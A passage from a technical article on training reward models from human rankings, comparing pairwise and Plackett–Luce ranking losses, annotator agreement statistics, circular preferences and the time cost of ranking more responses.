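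Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs, so a ranking of nine responses can leave far fewer than 36 pairs. If an annotator picks a favourite and ties the other eight, only eight pairs remain. Dividing the summed loss by 36 gives each pair the same weight as in a ranking without ties. Dividing by eight would make each pair count 4.5 times as much, although the annotator gave less information. Ouyang and colleagues' formula, as printed, divides by the full number of pairs, which seems the better rule.

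### Losses for a whole choice or a whole ranking

For their best-of-four choices, Ziegler and colleagues trained directly on the probability of each pick. If $b$ is the response that the annotator picked, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

Machine-learning researchers call this a softmax loss. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, so training with it as written would make the annotators' choices less likely. If three responses score 1, 0.5 and 0 and the annotator picks the first, the probability of that choice is 2.718/5.367, or 51%, and the loss is 0.680. Splitting the same choice into two pairs gives losses of 0.474 and 0.313, or 0.787 in total.

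The formula needs all K scores at once, so a developer cannot accidentally spread one choice over several updates. It also requires no correction for the number of responses. The gradient pushing up the favourite's score is one minus the probability that the model gave that response. If the scores start out equal, this is 0.75 for four responses and 0.89 for nine. If the developer instead splits the choice into pairs without correcting for the number of pairs, it is 1.5 for four responses and 4 for nine.

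The ranking loss extends this to a full ranking under the Plackett–Luce model. It adds up one softmax loss for each choice that the annotator makes, from the best response down to the last two:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}},$$

where $r_k$ is the score of the response in place $k$. The developers of the Starling chatbots trained their reward models with this loss. In the example, the first choice costs 0.680 as before. The second choice is between scores of 0.5 and 0 and costs 0.474, so the ranking loss is 1.154. It is not meaningful to compare this with the 1.261 from the pair loss, because one is based on the probability of a ranking and the other on a product of separate pair probabilities.

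Training depends on how each loss moves the scores. The slope of the ranking loss for a response is also simple. It is the number of times the annotator is expected to pick that response under the model, minus the actual number. The table gives both calculations for the example, with positive numbers where the loss pushes a score up.

| Response | Score | Pairs won / expected | Push from pair loss | Times picked / expected | Push from ranking loss |
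|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 / 1.35 | +0.65 | 1 / 0.51 | +0.49 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 / 1.00 | 0 | 1 / 0.93 | +0.07 |
| Third | 0 | 0 / 0.65 | −0.65 | 0 / 0.56 | −0.56 |

The pair loss treats the top and bottom of the ranking alike, while the ranking loss does not. The difference is clearer when the annotator disagrees with the model. If the annotator moves the third response to the top, giving the order 3, 1, 2, the undivided pair loss is 2.76 and the ranking loss is 2.15. If the annotator instead moves the first response to the bottom, giving 2, 3, 1, the pair loss is again 2.76, but the ranking loss is 2.49. Under Plackett–Luce, a poor response is more likely to end up first than a good one is to end up last. A developer who chooses the ranking loss is assuming that annotators' errors follow the same pattern, which is an empirical question.

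The two losses take almost the same amount of compute, since both need K scored responses and some arithmetic on K numbers. Ties are easier to handle with the pair loss, because the program can skip a tied pair. The ranking loss has no term for a tie. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of every strict order compatible with the ties. There are two such orders for one tied pair but 40,320 when an annotator ties eight responses. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties, so the pair loss suited their data better.

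Developers can also use rankings to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with the drift penalty $\beta$, the best possible language model $\pi$ satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + c(x)$, where $\rho$ is the original model and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimisation replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with the right-hand side of this equation and trains $\pi$ to fit the comparisons. The unknown $c(x)$ cancels out in both the pairwise loss and the ranking loss, because all the responses answer the same prompt, so either loss works. Training still requires the probability of each response under both models, so computing these once per response saves as much computation as it does for a reward model. Repeated updates on the same text could also cause the same kind of memorisation.

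### Tests of the pair loss against the ranking loss

When simulated annotators followed Plackett–Luce exactly, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found a smaller error with the ranking loss than with the pair loss. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, favour the pair loss because it took less computing time and gave better results. Their simulated annotators also followed Plackett–Luce, but their algorithm chooses which responses the annotator will rank, looking for the set that will reduce its uncertainty most.

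In Lee and colleagues' main simulation, each prompt had 100 possible responses, each described by five numbers. In each of 200 rounds, the algorithm chose up to K responses, received a ranking of them and updated its weights. Lee and colleagues then measured the difference in reward between the best response and the one the algorithm scored highest. With K = 5, this gap averaged 0.04 over 20 runs with the ranking loss and 0.02 with the pair loss.

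Much of this advantage probably comes from the choice of responses rather than from what the algorithm learned from a given ranking. To choose a set of responses, the ranking-loss version has to average over the set's possible rankings, which Lee and colleagues approximated with only five random rankings. The pair-loss version can compute its criterion exactly, and Lee and colleagues attribute its better results to this difference. The two versions ended up with different responses to rank, so the experiment did not compare the two losses on the same data.

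Their other methods give a cleaner comparison. When the algorithm picked five responses at random, the lost reward was 0.08 with the ranking loss and 0.07 with the pair loss. Another method always used two responses, which makes the two losses the same formula. Its lost reward was 0.14 in one set of runs and 0.13 in the other, so a gap of 0.01 can arise even when the losses are identical.

Over 200 rounds with K = 10, the ranking-loss version took 6.89 seconds of computing time and the pair-loss version took 1.31 seconds. Again, the saving comes from choosing the responses faster. Lee and colleagues update the weights once for each pair, and they calculate that these updates take more computation than those for the ranking loss, growing with $K^3$ rather than $K^2$. The saving would disappear for a developer who samples K responses at random and has an annotator rank them all, because there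 is no selection step.

Updating after every pair is also close to the practice that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. It did no obvious harm here, presumably because the algorithm adjusted only a few weights on fixed descriptions of the responses and could not memorise texts. Lee and colleagues also ran experiments on two text datasets. They represented each response by 2,048 numbers taken from a language model and used an existing reward model in place of the annotator. They used only the pair loss in these experiments, so the results don't show which loss is better.

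Katkuri and colleagues tested the two losses on simulated robot arms that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, ranked three, four or five images at a time by how close the robot was to finishing its task. The reward model learned from four new rankings in each of 182 rounds, and the robot's control program trained on the reward model's scores. The table gives the success rate in 20 attempts after 100,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

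| Task | K | Ranking loss | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The pair loss did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54%, against 52% for the ranking loss. Only one difference, for pressing the button with K = 5, was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.045), and its p-value rose to 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues cautiously suggest that keeping the whole ranking may help when it contains more candidates. Their other results with K = 5 give little support to this idea, since the pair loss was 8 points ahead on the drawer and 7 points behind on the door.

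Success rates varied so much between runs that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, the success rate in one run was 15% with the ranking loss and 100% with the pair loss. In another run, the rates were 85% and 0%, respectively. The averages were 49% and 55%.

The design also limits how far the results apply to language models. Each run ranked images from its own robot's attempts, so the two losses were not compared on identical rankings. In every round, the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, so images were repeated under either loss. The experiment therefore cannot test whether grouping prevents overfitting in a single pass. The rankings came from a vision-language model, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern from people's.

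A direct test for text would train the same reward model with each loss on one set of human rankings, keeping each ranking in one batch element both times. Evaluating the models by log loss on extracted pairs would favour the pair loss, and using the probability of whole rankings would favour the ranking loss, because each loss optimises the measure that favours it. Separate pairwise judgements of new responses, by annotators who had not ranked them, would favour neither. Until such a test finds a clear difference, the pair loss is more practical because it copes with ties and does not depend on the order in which annotators make their choices.

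## How consistently people rank

Under either loss, a reward model can learn only the preferences that annotators express with some consistency. Developers usually measure this consistency by having two people judge the same responses and counting how often they agree, and sometimes by having one person judge the same responses twice. The resulting percentages look similar across projects, but their meaning depends on the task.

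### What an agreement rate means

Two people who answer at random agree on half of pairwise comparisons if ties aren't allowed, a quarter of best-of-four choices, and one in 24 full rankings of four responses. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore poor for pairs but fairly good for a best-of-four choice.

The usual correction is a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P(E)$ is the rate that chance would produce. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

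Two annotators' rankings rarely match exactly, so researchers split each ranking into pairs of responses and count the pairs that both annotators put in the same order. If two rankings of four responses differ only by a swap of two adjacent responses, they agree on five of the six pairs. Without ties, kappa for the pairs equals Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Both are 0.67 in this example.

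Kappa makes it easier to compare agreement between tasks, but it doesn't put them on one scale. Suppose one of four responses has weight 10 under the Plackett–Luce model and the other three each have weight 1. Two annotators who choose as the model describes will pick the same favourite 61% of the time, for a kappa of 0.48. If the same annotators compare every pair of these responses instead, they will agree on 83% of the pairs that include the good response and 50% of the rest, which averages to 67%, for a kappa of 0.33. Kappa is lower for the pairs because half of them are between equally good responses, a comparison that choosing the best of four mostly avoids.

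### Agreement in OpenAI's projects

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their best-of-four questions to five annotators each. Two of the researchers later answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, all with responses from the original language model. The table gives these results next to pairwise figures from later OpenAI projects, with kappa calculated from the chance rates above.

| Task | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
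|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, cheerful text | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| | Researcher and hired annotator | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Two hired annotators | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Best of four, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and hired annotator | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two hired annotators | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Pairs, Reddit summaries (2020) | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
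| Pairs, InstructGPT | Two training annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| | Two separately hired annotators | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired annotators, but its appendix gives them as the agreement between two hired annotators. The appendix is probably right. It reports a margin of 2 percentage points for these figures and 5 for those involving the researchers, which would make sense if the smaller margin came from the larger set of answers by hired annotators.

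When comparing summaries, hired annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The difference is not much larger than the margins of error, but it fits the researchers' suspicion that some annotators were checking whether a summary copied the source. People who share a shortcut agree with each other, so high agreement does not prove that they are judging what the developer wants.

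Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same suppliers, took no screening test and contributed no training data, but its members agreed 77.3% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that screening made the rankings more consistent, even though the test was partly meant to select people who ranked as the researchers would. However, the two groups may not have judged equally difficult responses.

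InstructGPT's reward models predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator did. Their accuracy was 72.4%, or 69.6% for training annotators whose comparisons they had not seen.

A reward model could predict an annotator's choices better than another annotator would, because it can learn the majority preference while any single annotator sometimes departs from it. How much better depends on why people disagree. If all pairs are equally hard, 72.6% agreement between annotators means that each one sides with the majority 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would also predict 84% of their choices. But if 45% of the pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the rest, no model can predict more than 72.6% of the choices.

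In its review of earlier work, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that annotators in the 2020 summarization project agreed 72% of the time, and that using the majority answer of three annotators raised the rate to 77%. The rate would rise to 78% if all pairs were equally hard, and would not rise at all if the pairs were a mixture of obvious choices and coin flips. The actual result is evidently closer to the first case, so many disagreements were slips on pairs where most people would lean the same way. The review also reports that agreement reached 95% when people discussed the comparisons with each other. Some of them may have given in, but others probably noticed something they had missed.

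### Ranking five translations at a time

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition in which people judge the output of translation systems. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2007 WMT replaced five-point scales for fluency and accuracy with rankings of five translations so that annotators would agree more often.

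Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, analysed the rankings from the 2010 competition. Annotators saw a sentence, a human reference translation, and five translations to rank from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers extracted ten pairwise comparisons from each ranking. They collected an average of about 960 rankings for each of eight language pairs. They also showed some sentences to more than one annotator, and some to the same annotator more than once.

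Over all the extracted pairs, kappa was 0.49 between annotators and 0.63 when the same annotator ranked the same translations twice. The organisers assumed that chance agreement was one third, because each pair has three possible verdicts (better, worse or tied). This implies that annotators disagreed with each other on about 34% of pairs and with themselves on about 24%, so much of the disagreement between people looks like inconsistency within a person.

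Bojar and colleagues argue that one third is too low for chance agreement. An annotator who clicks at random gives each translation one of five ranks, so two translations tie one time in five, and random clickers would agree 36% of the time. Using the share of ties in the real data, 16.8%, raises chance agreement to 37.4% and lowers kappa between annotators from 0.49 to 0.45, the same as for InstructGPT's training annotators. The correction matters more for individuals, because people who tie most translations will often agree with each other whether or not they read carefully.

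The figures also include some easy pairs, because the organisers put the reference translation among the five to be ranked as a check on careless work. Annotators placed it level with or above the other translation in about 96% of its pairs. Without those pairs, kappa between annotators falls to 0.40 under the corrected calculation. The organisers cited a rule of thumb that sets 0.4 as the lower limit for "moderate" agreement. Bojar and colleagues mention a stricter one that treats anything below 0.67 as too weak for even tentative conclusions.

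Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, tested whether trained linguists would rank more consistently than the researchers who usually did the ranking. Translation students ranked English–German output from the 2013 competition, again five translations at a time. In a pilot with 26 people, kappa was 0.49 between annotators and 0.75 for repeated judgements, compared with 0.45 and 0.65 for the WMT researchers. In the main study, with 37 students, the figures were 0.51 and 0.77.

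The advantage in repeated judgements is probably smaller than it looks. The pilot's results list a chance rate for each of 17 annotators, and ten of these rates are below one third, the lowest possible value with three verdicts. A chance rate that is too low makes kappa too high. On average, the 17 annotators gave the same verdict twice on 80% of pairs, so with chance rates of at least one third, their average kappa cannot exceed 0.70. Three annotators had perfect scores, and some ranked so few repeated sentences that their individual rates are unreliable.

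The gain in agreement between different people was small in both rounds. Vela and van Genabith suggest that the task may not require specialised knowledge, since annotators only had to compare translations with the source and the reference. Most students complained that translations of roughly similar quality were very difficult to rank.

### The closest tests of ranking against simpler tasks

No published experiment appears to have had the same annotators judge the same chatbot responses both as a ranking and as separate pairs. Under the Plackett–Luce model, two annotators should agree equally often in both formats. Lower agreement in rankings would mean that ranking made people less careful, and higher agreement would mean that seeing more responses helped them judge.

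The closest test is an experiment by Gooding and colleagues, which compared picking the best of five summaries with ranking as many of the top summaries as the annotator wished. Six trained annotators at Google judged summaries of web articles, some written by language models and some by people. Each format covered 500 articles, and three annotators judged each article.

The average kappa for choosing the best summary was 0.59 when annotators only had to pick one and 0.46 when they also ranked other summaries. If annotators chose each of the five summaries equally often, these figures correspond to agreement of 67% and 57%. Gooding and colleagues think agreement dropped partly because ranking took more mental effort.

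However, the ranking task also introduced a new interface, in which annotators could highlight words, after they had used the old one for at least six months. Agreement in the new interface rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, closing almost half the gap, so unfamiliarity explains part of the difference. The articles were different too. Asking annotators to rank more than their first choice may make even that choice less reliable, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effects of the new interface and different articles.

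The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting, and Gooding and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between these changes and agreement. A developer who collects rankings could use these changes to spot uncertain answers and send the sets with many changes to a second person.

Han and colleagues tried two interfaces for their best-and-worst task with product reviews. In one, annotators ticked the best and worst of four reviews. In the other, they dragged all four along a vertical line, which gave a full ranking and the distances between reviews. The dragged rankings matched customers' star ratings less closely, with more variation and more reviews badly out of place. Dragging requires finer decisions, including about distance, so this result does not show that ranking alone was responsible.

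According to *Manual Metrics*, a bibliography page on human evaluation of translation, Vilar and colleagues (2007) claim that annotators agree more with each other and with their own earlier judgments when they compare two systems at a time. Song and colleagues also expect that showing more than two translations increases mental effort and may reduce agreement, but they did not test this.

### Whether the question or the person changes the answer

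Rankings may also differ from other kinds of judgement because the questions draw attention to different qualities. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 annotators rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The paper calls these pairwise choices "rankings", although nobody ordered more than two responses. Four people judged each item. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into preferences and compared them with the direct choices.

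The two sets of preferences disagreed in 58% of cases according to the text, or 59.4% according to the full table. This sounds alarming, but most of the disagreement involved ties:

| Ratings and pairwise choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| One tied, the other preferred a response | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed 66% of the time when both produced a clear preference. Ratings produce more ties because two decent responses often get the same score, and about 80% of responses scored above 4.

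When Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agreed on the pairwise choices alone, they used a more lenient rule, which counted half an agreement when one person marked a tie and the other had a preference. Under this rule, people agreed 62.7% of the time. Applying it to the comparison between ratings and choices gives 63.1%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 62.7% figure comes from comparing one person's answer with the majority of three. Even so, they suggest that switching from ratings to choices caused no more disagreement than switching from one group of people to another.

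The agreement was also low in absolute terms. Verdicts matched 40.6% of the time, only slightly above the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same shares of ties. This is partly because the comparisons were hard. The responses all came from one model and were often close in quality, and people's pairwise answers were more divided where ratings and choices disagreed.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of what else might explain it. Its abstract says that people gave higher ratings to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. But in the example that the paper describes in detail, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one, and those who rated them marked it down for its density.

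The feedback format also affected how reward models scored in evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both collected from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to a prompt, and people judged the pick against a response from a stronger model. When people compared the two responses directly, the reward model trained on pairs raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%. When people rated each response separately, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, so the advantage of pairs disappeared. An evaluation that uses the same format as the training data may therefore overstate how good the reward model is.

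In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) separated the effect of how a question is asked from the effect of who answers it. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. Each student rated both responses in a pair from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between them.

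Two students agreed on 54% of pairs when the researchers inferred their preferences from ratings, and on 59% when the students chose directly. After correction for chance, choosing directly had almost no advantage, with a kappa of 0.40 against 0.38 for ratings. One student's ratings and choices matched on 60% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.50, so switching between rating and choosing caused less disagreement than switching students. Some of the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues found probably also came from differences between people, since different people did each task.

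Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of judging depends more on the annotation task than on the responses, because the two formats led to disagreements on different items. The amount of disagreement about an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. But with two students per item, a single unusual answer can make an easy item look ambiguous, so the correlation would be low even if the same items were difficult in both formats. About a quarter of the strongly disputed items were the same in both formats, compared with roughly 11% expected by chance.

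Song and colleagues found that showing annotators two translations side by side made their judgements more consistent, but mainly when they also had to explain them. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations shown together, or said which of two was better. All three methods used the same material, and three people judged each segment. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that works for any number of annotators.

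| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing between two translations, the task most like the comparisons used to train reward models, improved agreement by 0.02 or less. The larger improvement for English to German came from viewing the translations side by side and marking the errors in them. Annotators who saw both translations together also treated shared errors more consistently. For Chinese to English, they marked the same passage in both translations 68% of the time, compared with 27% when they saw the translations separately. For English to German, the figures were 79% and 45%.

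All the agreement levels are low, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. They had also collected the one-at-a-time judgements a year earlier for a different purpose. Annotators may rank responses more consistently if they identify specific faults first, as the yes-or-no questions in InstructGPT's interface could have led its annotators to do.

Consistency also depends on how clear the question is. In the study by Han and colleagues, ten people rated how positive each of 100 product reviews was by moving a slider. About 74% of the variation in single ratings came from real differences between reviews, which is high for ratings of separate items. When the researchers replaced the question with two, one about negative feelings and one about positive feelings, the figure fell to 65%. It is much easier to say whether a review is positive than whether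 a chatbot's answer is good, and this difference probably affects consistency more than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

### Circular preferences

Circular preferences can show up only when annotators judge pairs separately. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads, the sets of three responses in which they occur. In any set of three without a circle, one response beats both of the others. A response that wins $a_i$ of its comparisons is the winner in $a_i(a_i-1)/2$ sets of three, so the number of circular triads among K responses is

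$$d = \frac{K(K-1)(K-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2}.$$

Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Of the four possible sets of three responses, A wins the three that include it and the remaining one is circular, so $d$ is 1. The largest possible $d$ is 2 for four responses and 30 for nine. An annotator who answers at random produces an average $d$ of 1 for four responses and 21 for nine.

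Kendall and Babington Smith defined a coefficient of consistence as $1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d$ is the number of circular triads and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number possible for that many responses. An annotator with no circular triads scores 1. Random answers score 0.5 on average for four responses and 0.3 for nine, so a developer should compare the coefficient with those values instead of 0.

Circular triads can come from mistakes as well as from truly circular preferences. If an annotator has a clear order in mind but independently gets each pair wrong with probability $1-p$, a set of three responses comes out circular with probability $p(1-p)$. With the 84% estimated above for equally hard pairs, that is about 14%, or 12 of the 84 sets of three among nine responses. To tell mistakes from truly circular preferences, a developer has to repeat the comparisons and see whether the same circle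 keeps appearing.

People can have real circular preferences. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with slightly worse odds. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but chose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. Similarly, an annotator might prefer response B to A and C to B because each has a nicer style and is only slightly less accurate, but prefer A to C because the difference in accuracy is large enough to notice.

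Data on how often people's preferences among chatbot responses form circles are hard to find, because counting circles requires one person to judge every pair in a set. Bansal and colleagues' dataset has five responses per prompt, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged most of the pairs, but people judged only a random 500. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has two responses per prompt, so it cannot contain a circle. It is therefore unknown how much disagreement rankings hide by ruling out circles.

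### Length, order and fatigue

Annotators tend to agree less on longer texts. After leaving out pairs with the reference translation, Bojar and colleagues found reasonably high agreement in the 2010 translation data only for source sentences of up to ten words. Half of the sentences had 20 words or more. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer translations at a time or splitting long sentences into parts. Song and colleagues also found the highest agreement for the shortest third of their segments when annotators saw two translations side by side.

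These results are worrying for chatbot rankings, because ranking nine InstructGPT responses could mean reading thousands of words. But neither study varied the number of texts in a set while keeping their length constant. The recommendation to show fewer texts is a reasonable inference from the effect of length, though it has little direct evidence.

A response's position on the screen could also influence annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the response shown first in 43% of cases and the one shown second in 37%. This was probably not a position effect, because the first responses also did better when students rated them separately, getting the top rating 23% of the time, compared with 16% for the second responses. That check covers only pairs, though, and with nine responses an annotator might remember the first and last ones best or use the first as a standard for the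 rest.

If people tend to prefer responses at the top of the screen, a developer can limit the damage by shuffling the responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations. The reward model never sees the positions, so after shuffling, this preference only adds random errors to the labels. Without shuffling, the reward model could learn to prefer the style of whichever model version usually came first.

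The evidence on fatigue is mostly indirect. In Vela and van Genabith's pilot, only 14 of 26 people finished ranking 200 sets of five translations, and 19 of 37 did so in the main study, so many evidently found the work too long or tedious. The agreement rates come partly from those who finished, who may be more careful than average. In the experiment by Gooding and colleagues, annotators agreed more often towards the end, but they were paid a daily rate and were still getting used to the new interface.

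A developer could measure fatigue directly in two ways. One is to have annotators rank the same set of responses early and late in a working day, and see whether two late rankings agree less than two early ones. To check whether people get careless within one ranking, the developer could also take pairs from the bottom half of long rankings and ask other annotators to judge each pair separately. If these annotators disagree with the rankings more often than with separate judgements of the same pairs, the long list is causing the extra disagreement.

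## What ranking saves, and how many responses to rank

Long rankings may make annotators less consistent, so they are worthwhile only if they save enough time. The usual argument for them is that an annotator reads the prompt only once, however many responses follow it. Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason for showing four responses at a time. It suited their summarization tasks, where the source text could be 500 tokens long and a summary had at most 75, so four summaries together could be shorter than the source.

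Ranking saves less time on reading prompts for chatbots. Most of InstructGPT's prompts were short, and reading a short prompt once instead of four times saves little unless the annotator needs a while to work out what it asks for. But ranking also saves time on reading responses, because an annotator who has read a response once can compare it with several others.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an annotator needs 60 seconds to read and understand a prompt, 30 seconds to read each response, and 10 seconds for each comparison made while sorting. These are invented numbers. Sorting K responses takes about $\log_2(K!)$ comparisons if the annotator wastes none, so a ranking takes

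$$60 + 30K + 10\log_2(K!)$$

seconds. That is 130 seconds for two responses, 226 for four and 515 for nine. Dividing by the number of extracted pairs gives 130, 38 and 14 seconds per pair, so ranking nine responses looks nine times as fast as comparing two.

This overstates the saving, because the extracted pairs partly repeat each other. Each comparison made while sorting gives at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a full ranking of $K$ responses contains at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. That limit is 4.6 bits for the six pairs from four responses, and 18.5 bits for the 36 pairs from nine.

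Even that limit is generous, since part of any ranking is chance. An annotator who ranks nine responses at random also produces 18.5 bits, and they are worthless. A better measure is the number of separate pairwise comparisons that would make the reward model's scores equally precise. If the responses are equally good and annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model, the pairs from one ranking have (K+1)/3 times the noise of independent pairs. Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the worth of a ranking in separate comparisons:

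$$m = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}.$$

| K | Seconds per ranking | Extracted pairs | Bits, at most | Worth in separate comparisons (m) | Seconds per extracted pair | Seconds per separate comparison's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 176 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 59 | 78 |
| 4 | 226 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 38 | 63 |
| 6 | 335 | 15 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 22 | 52 |
| 9 | 515 | 36 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 14 | 48 |

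By this measure, ranking nine responses is 2.7 times as fast as comparing two. Most of the saving comes from going from two responses to four, which cuts the time needed to collect the equivalent of one comparison by 67 seconds. Going from four to nine cuts it by only another 15. If annotators rank nine responses so carelessly that the ranking loses a quarter of its worth, ranking nine has no advantage over ranking four. Training with the ranking loss instead of the pair loss raises a ranking's worth slightly, to 3.8 comparisons for four responses and 12.3 for nine.

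A best-of-K choice does much worse. Under the same assumptions it is worth $2(K-1)/K$ separate comparisons, which is 1.5 for four responses and never reaches 2, however large K is. In the timing model, reading four responses and choosing the best takes 210 seconds, or 140 seconds per equivalent comparison, which is slower than showing two responses. But if the prompt is a document that takes five minutes to read and each summary takes 20 seconds, a pair takes 350 seconds and a best-of-four choice takes 273 seconds per equivalent comparison. The best-of-four design that Ziegler and colleagues used therefore makes sense for summaries but is doubtful for short questions with long answers.

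### Measured annotation times

Annotation times vary widely, even when the annotator makes only one judgement. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. They took 56 to 57 seconds per item on average, after the researchers removed pauses longer than 30 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to queries picked for their difficulty. This roughly sevenfold difference for the same kind of judgement suggests that the material affects annotation time far more than the format does.

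*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that comparing four responses took about six minutes per question. Workers read the question, background passages and the four responses, then gave a preference for each of the six pairs, with ties allowed. At $1.65 per question, each pair cost about 28 cents and took about a minute. The paper gives the same time for marking the errors in a single response, although its wording could mean that the two tasks together took six minutes.

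These studies differ in their tasks, texts and participants, so they can't be combined to estimate how much time an extra response adds. No published study appears to have timed the same annotators on the same prompts with two, four and nine responses. This test would be easy to run, since most annotation software already records times.

In the meantime, a developer can check how much the conclusion depends on the invented numbers. The table compares the first set with two others, which also allow 10 seconds for each comparison while sorting. In the second set, the prompt takes 30 seconds and each response takes 190, so a single comparison takes 420 seconds, close to the time measured for difficult queries. In the third, the prompt is the five-minute document and each response takes 20 seconds.

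| Task | Seconds for one pair | Speed-up, K = 4 | Speed-up, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium prompt, short responses | 130 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Short prompt, long responses | 420 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Long document, short summaries | 350 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The speed-ups are based on the number of separate comparisons a ranking is worth, not the number of pairs extracted from it. Ranking saves time even when the prompt takes almost no time to read, because each response helps to place several others. Reading the prompt once for several responses makes a large difference only when the prompt takes much longer to read than a response.

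Annotators can also produce more training pairs without reading more responses. In the study with the 419-second comparisons, they could mark passages they liked or disliked in the two responses. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite gave one more training pair. Annotators marked about 4.7 disliked passages per response, so one task produced 10.4 pairs on average and took 455 seconds, 9% longer than a comparison alone. The paper reports that this is more than nine times as fast per pair. That figure has the same weakness as the count of extracted pairs, because all 10.4 pairs come from one prompt and two original responses, and a language model wrote most of the preferred versions. Still, this method is a serious alternative to ranking when responses are long, since an annotator who has already spent several minutes on a text can mark what is wrong with it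 in little extra time.

### What the theory promises for larger K

Early mathematical guarantees gave no reason to rank more than two responses. Zhu and colleagues' error limit for full rankings grows with K², where K is the number of responses ranked. The limits in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) and in Thekumparampil and colleagues' work grow with K³, which makes them about 91 times larger for nine responses than for two. But these are worst-case limits, and their growth with K is due more to the proofs than to rankings themselves.

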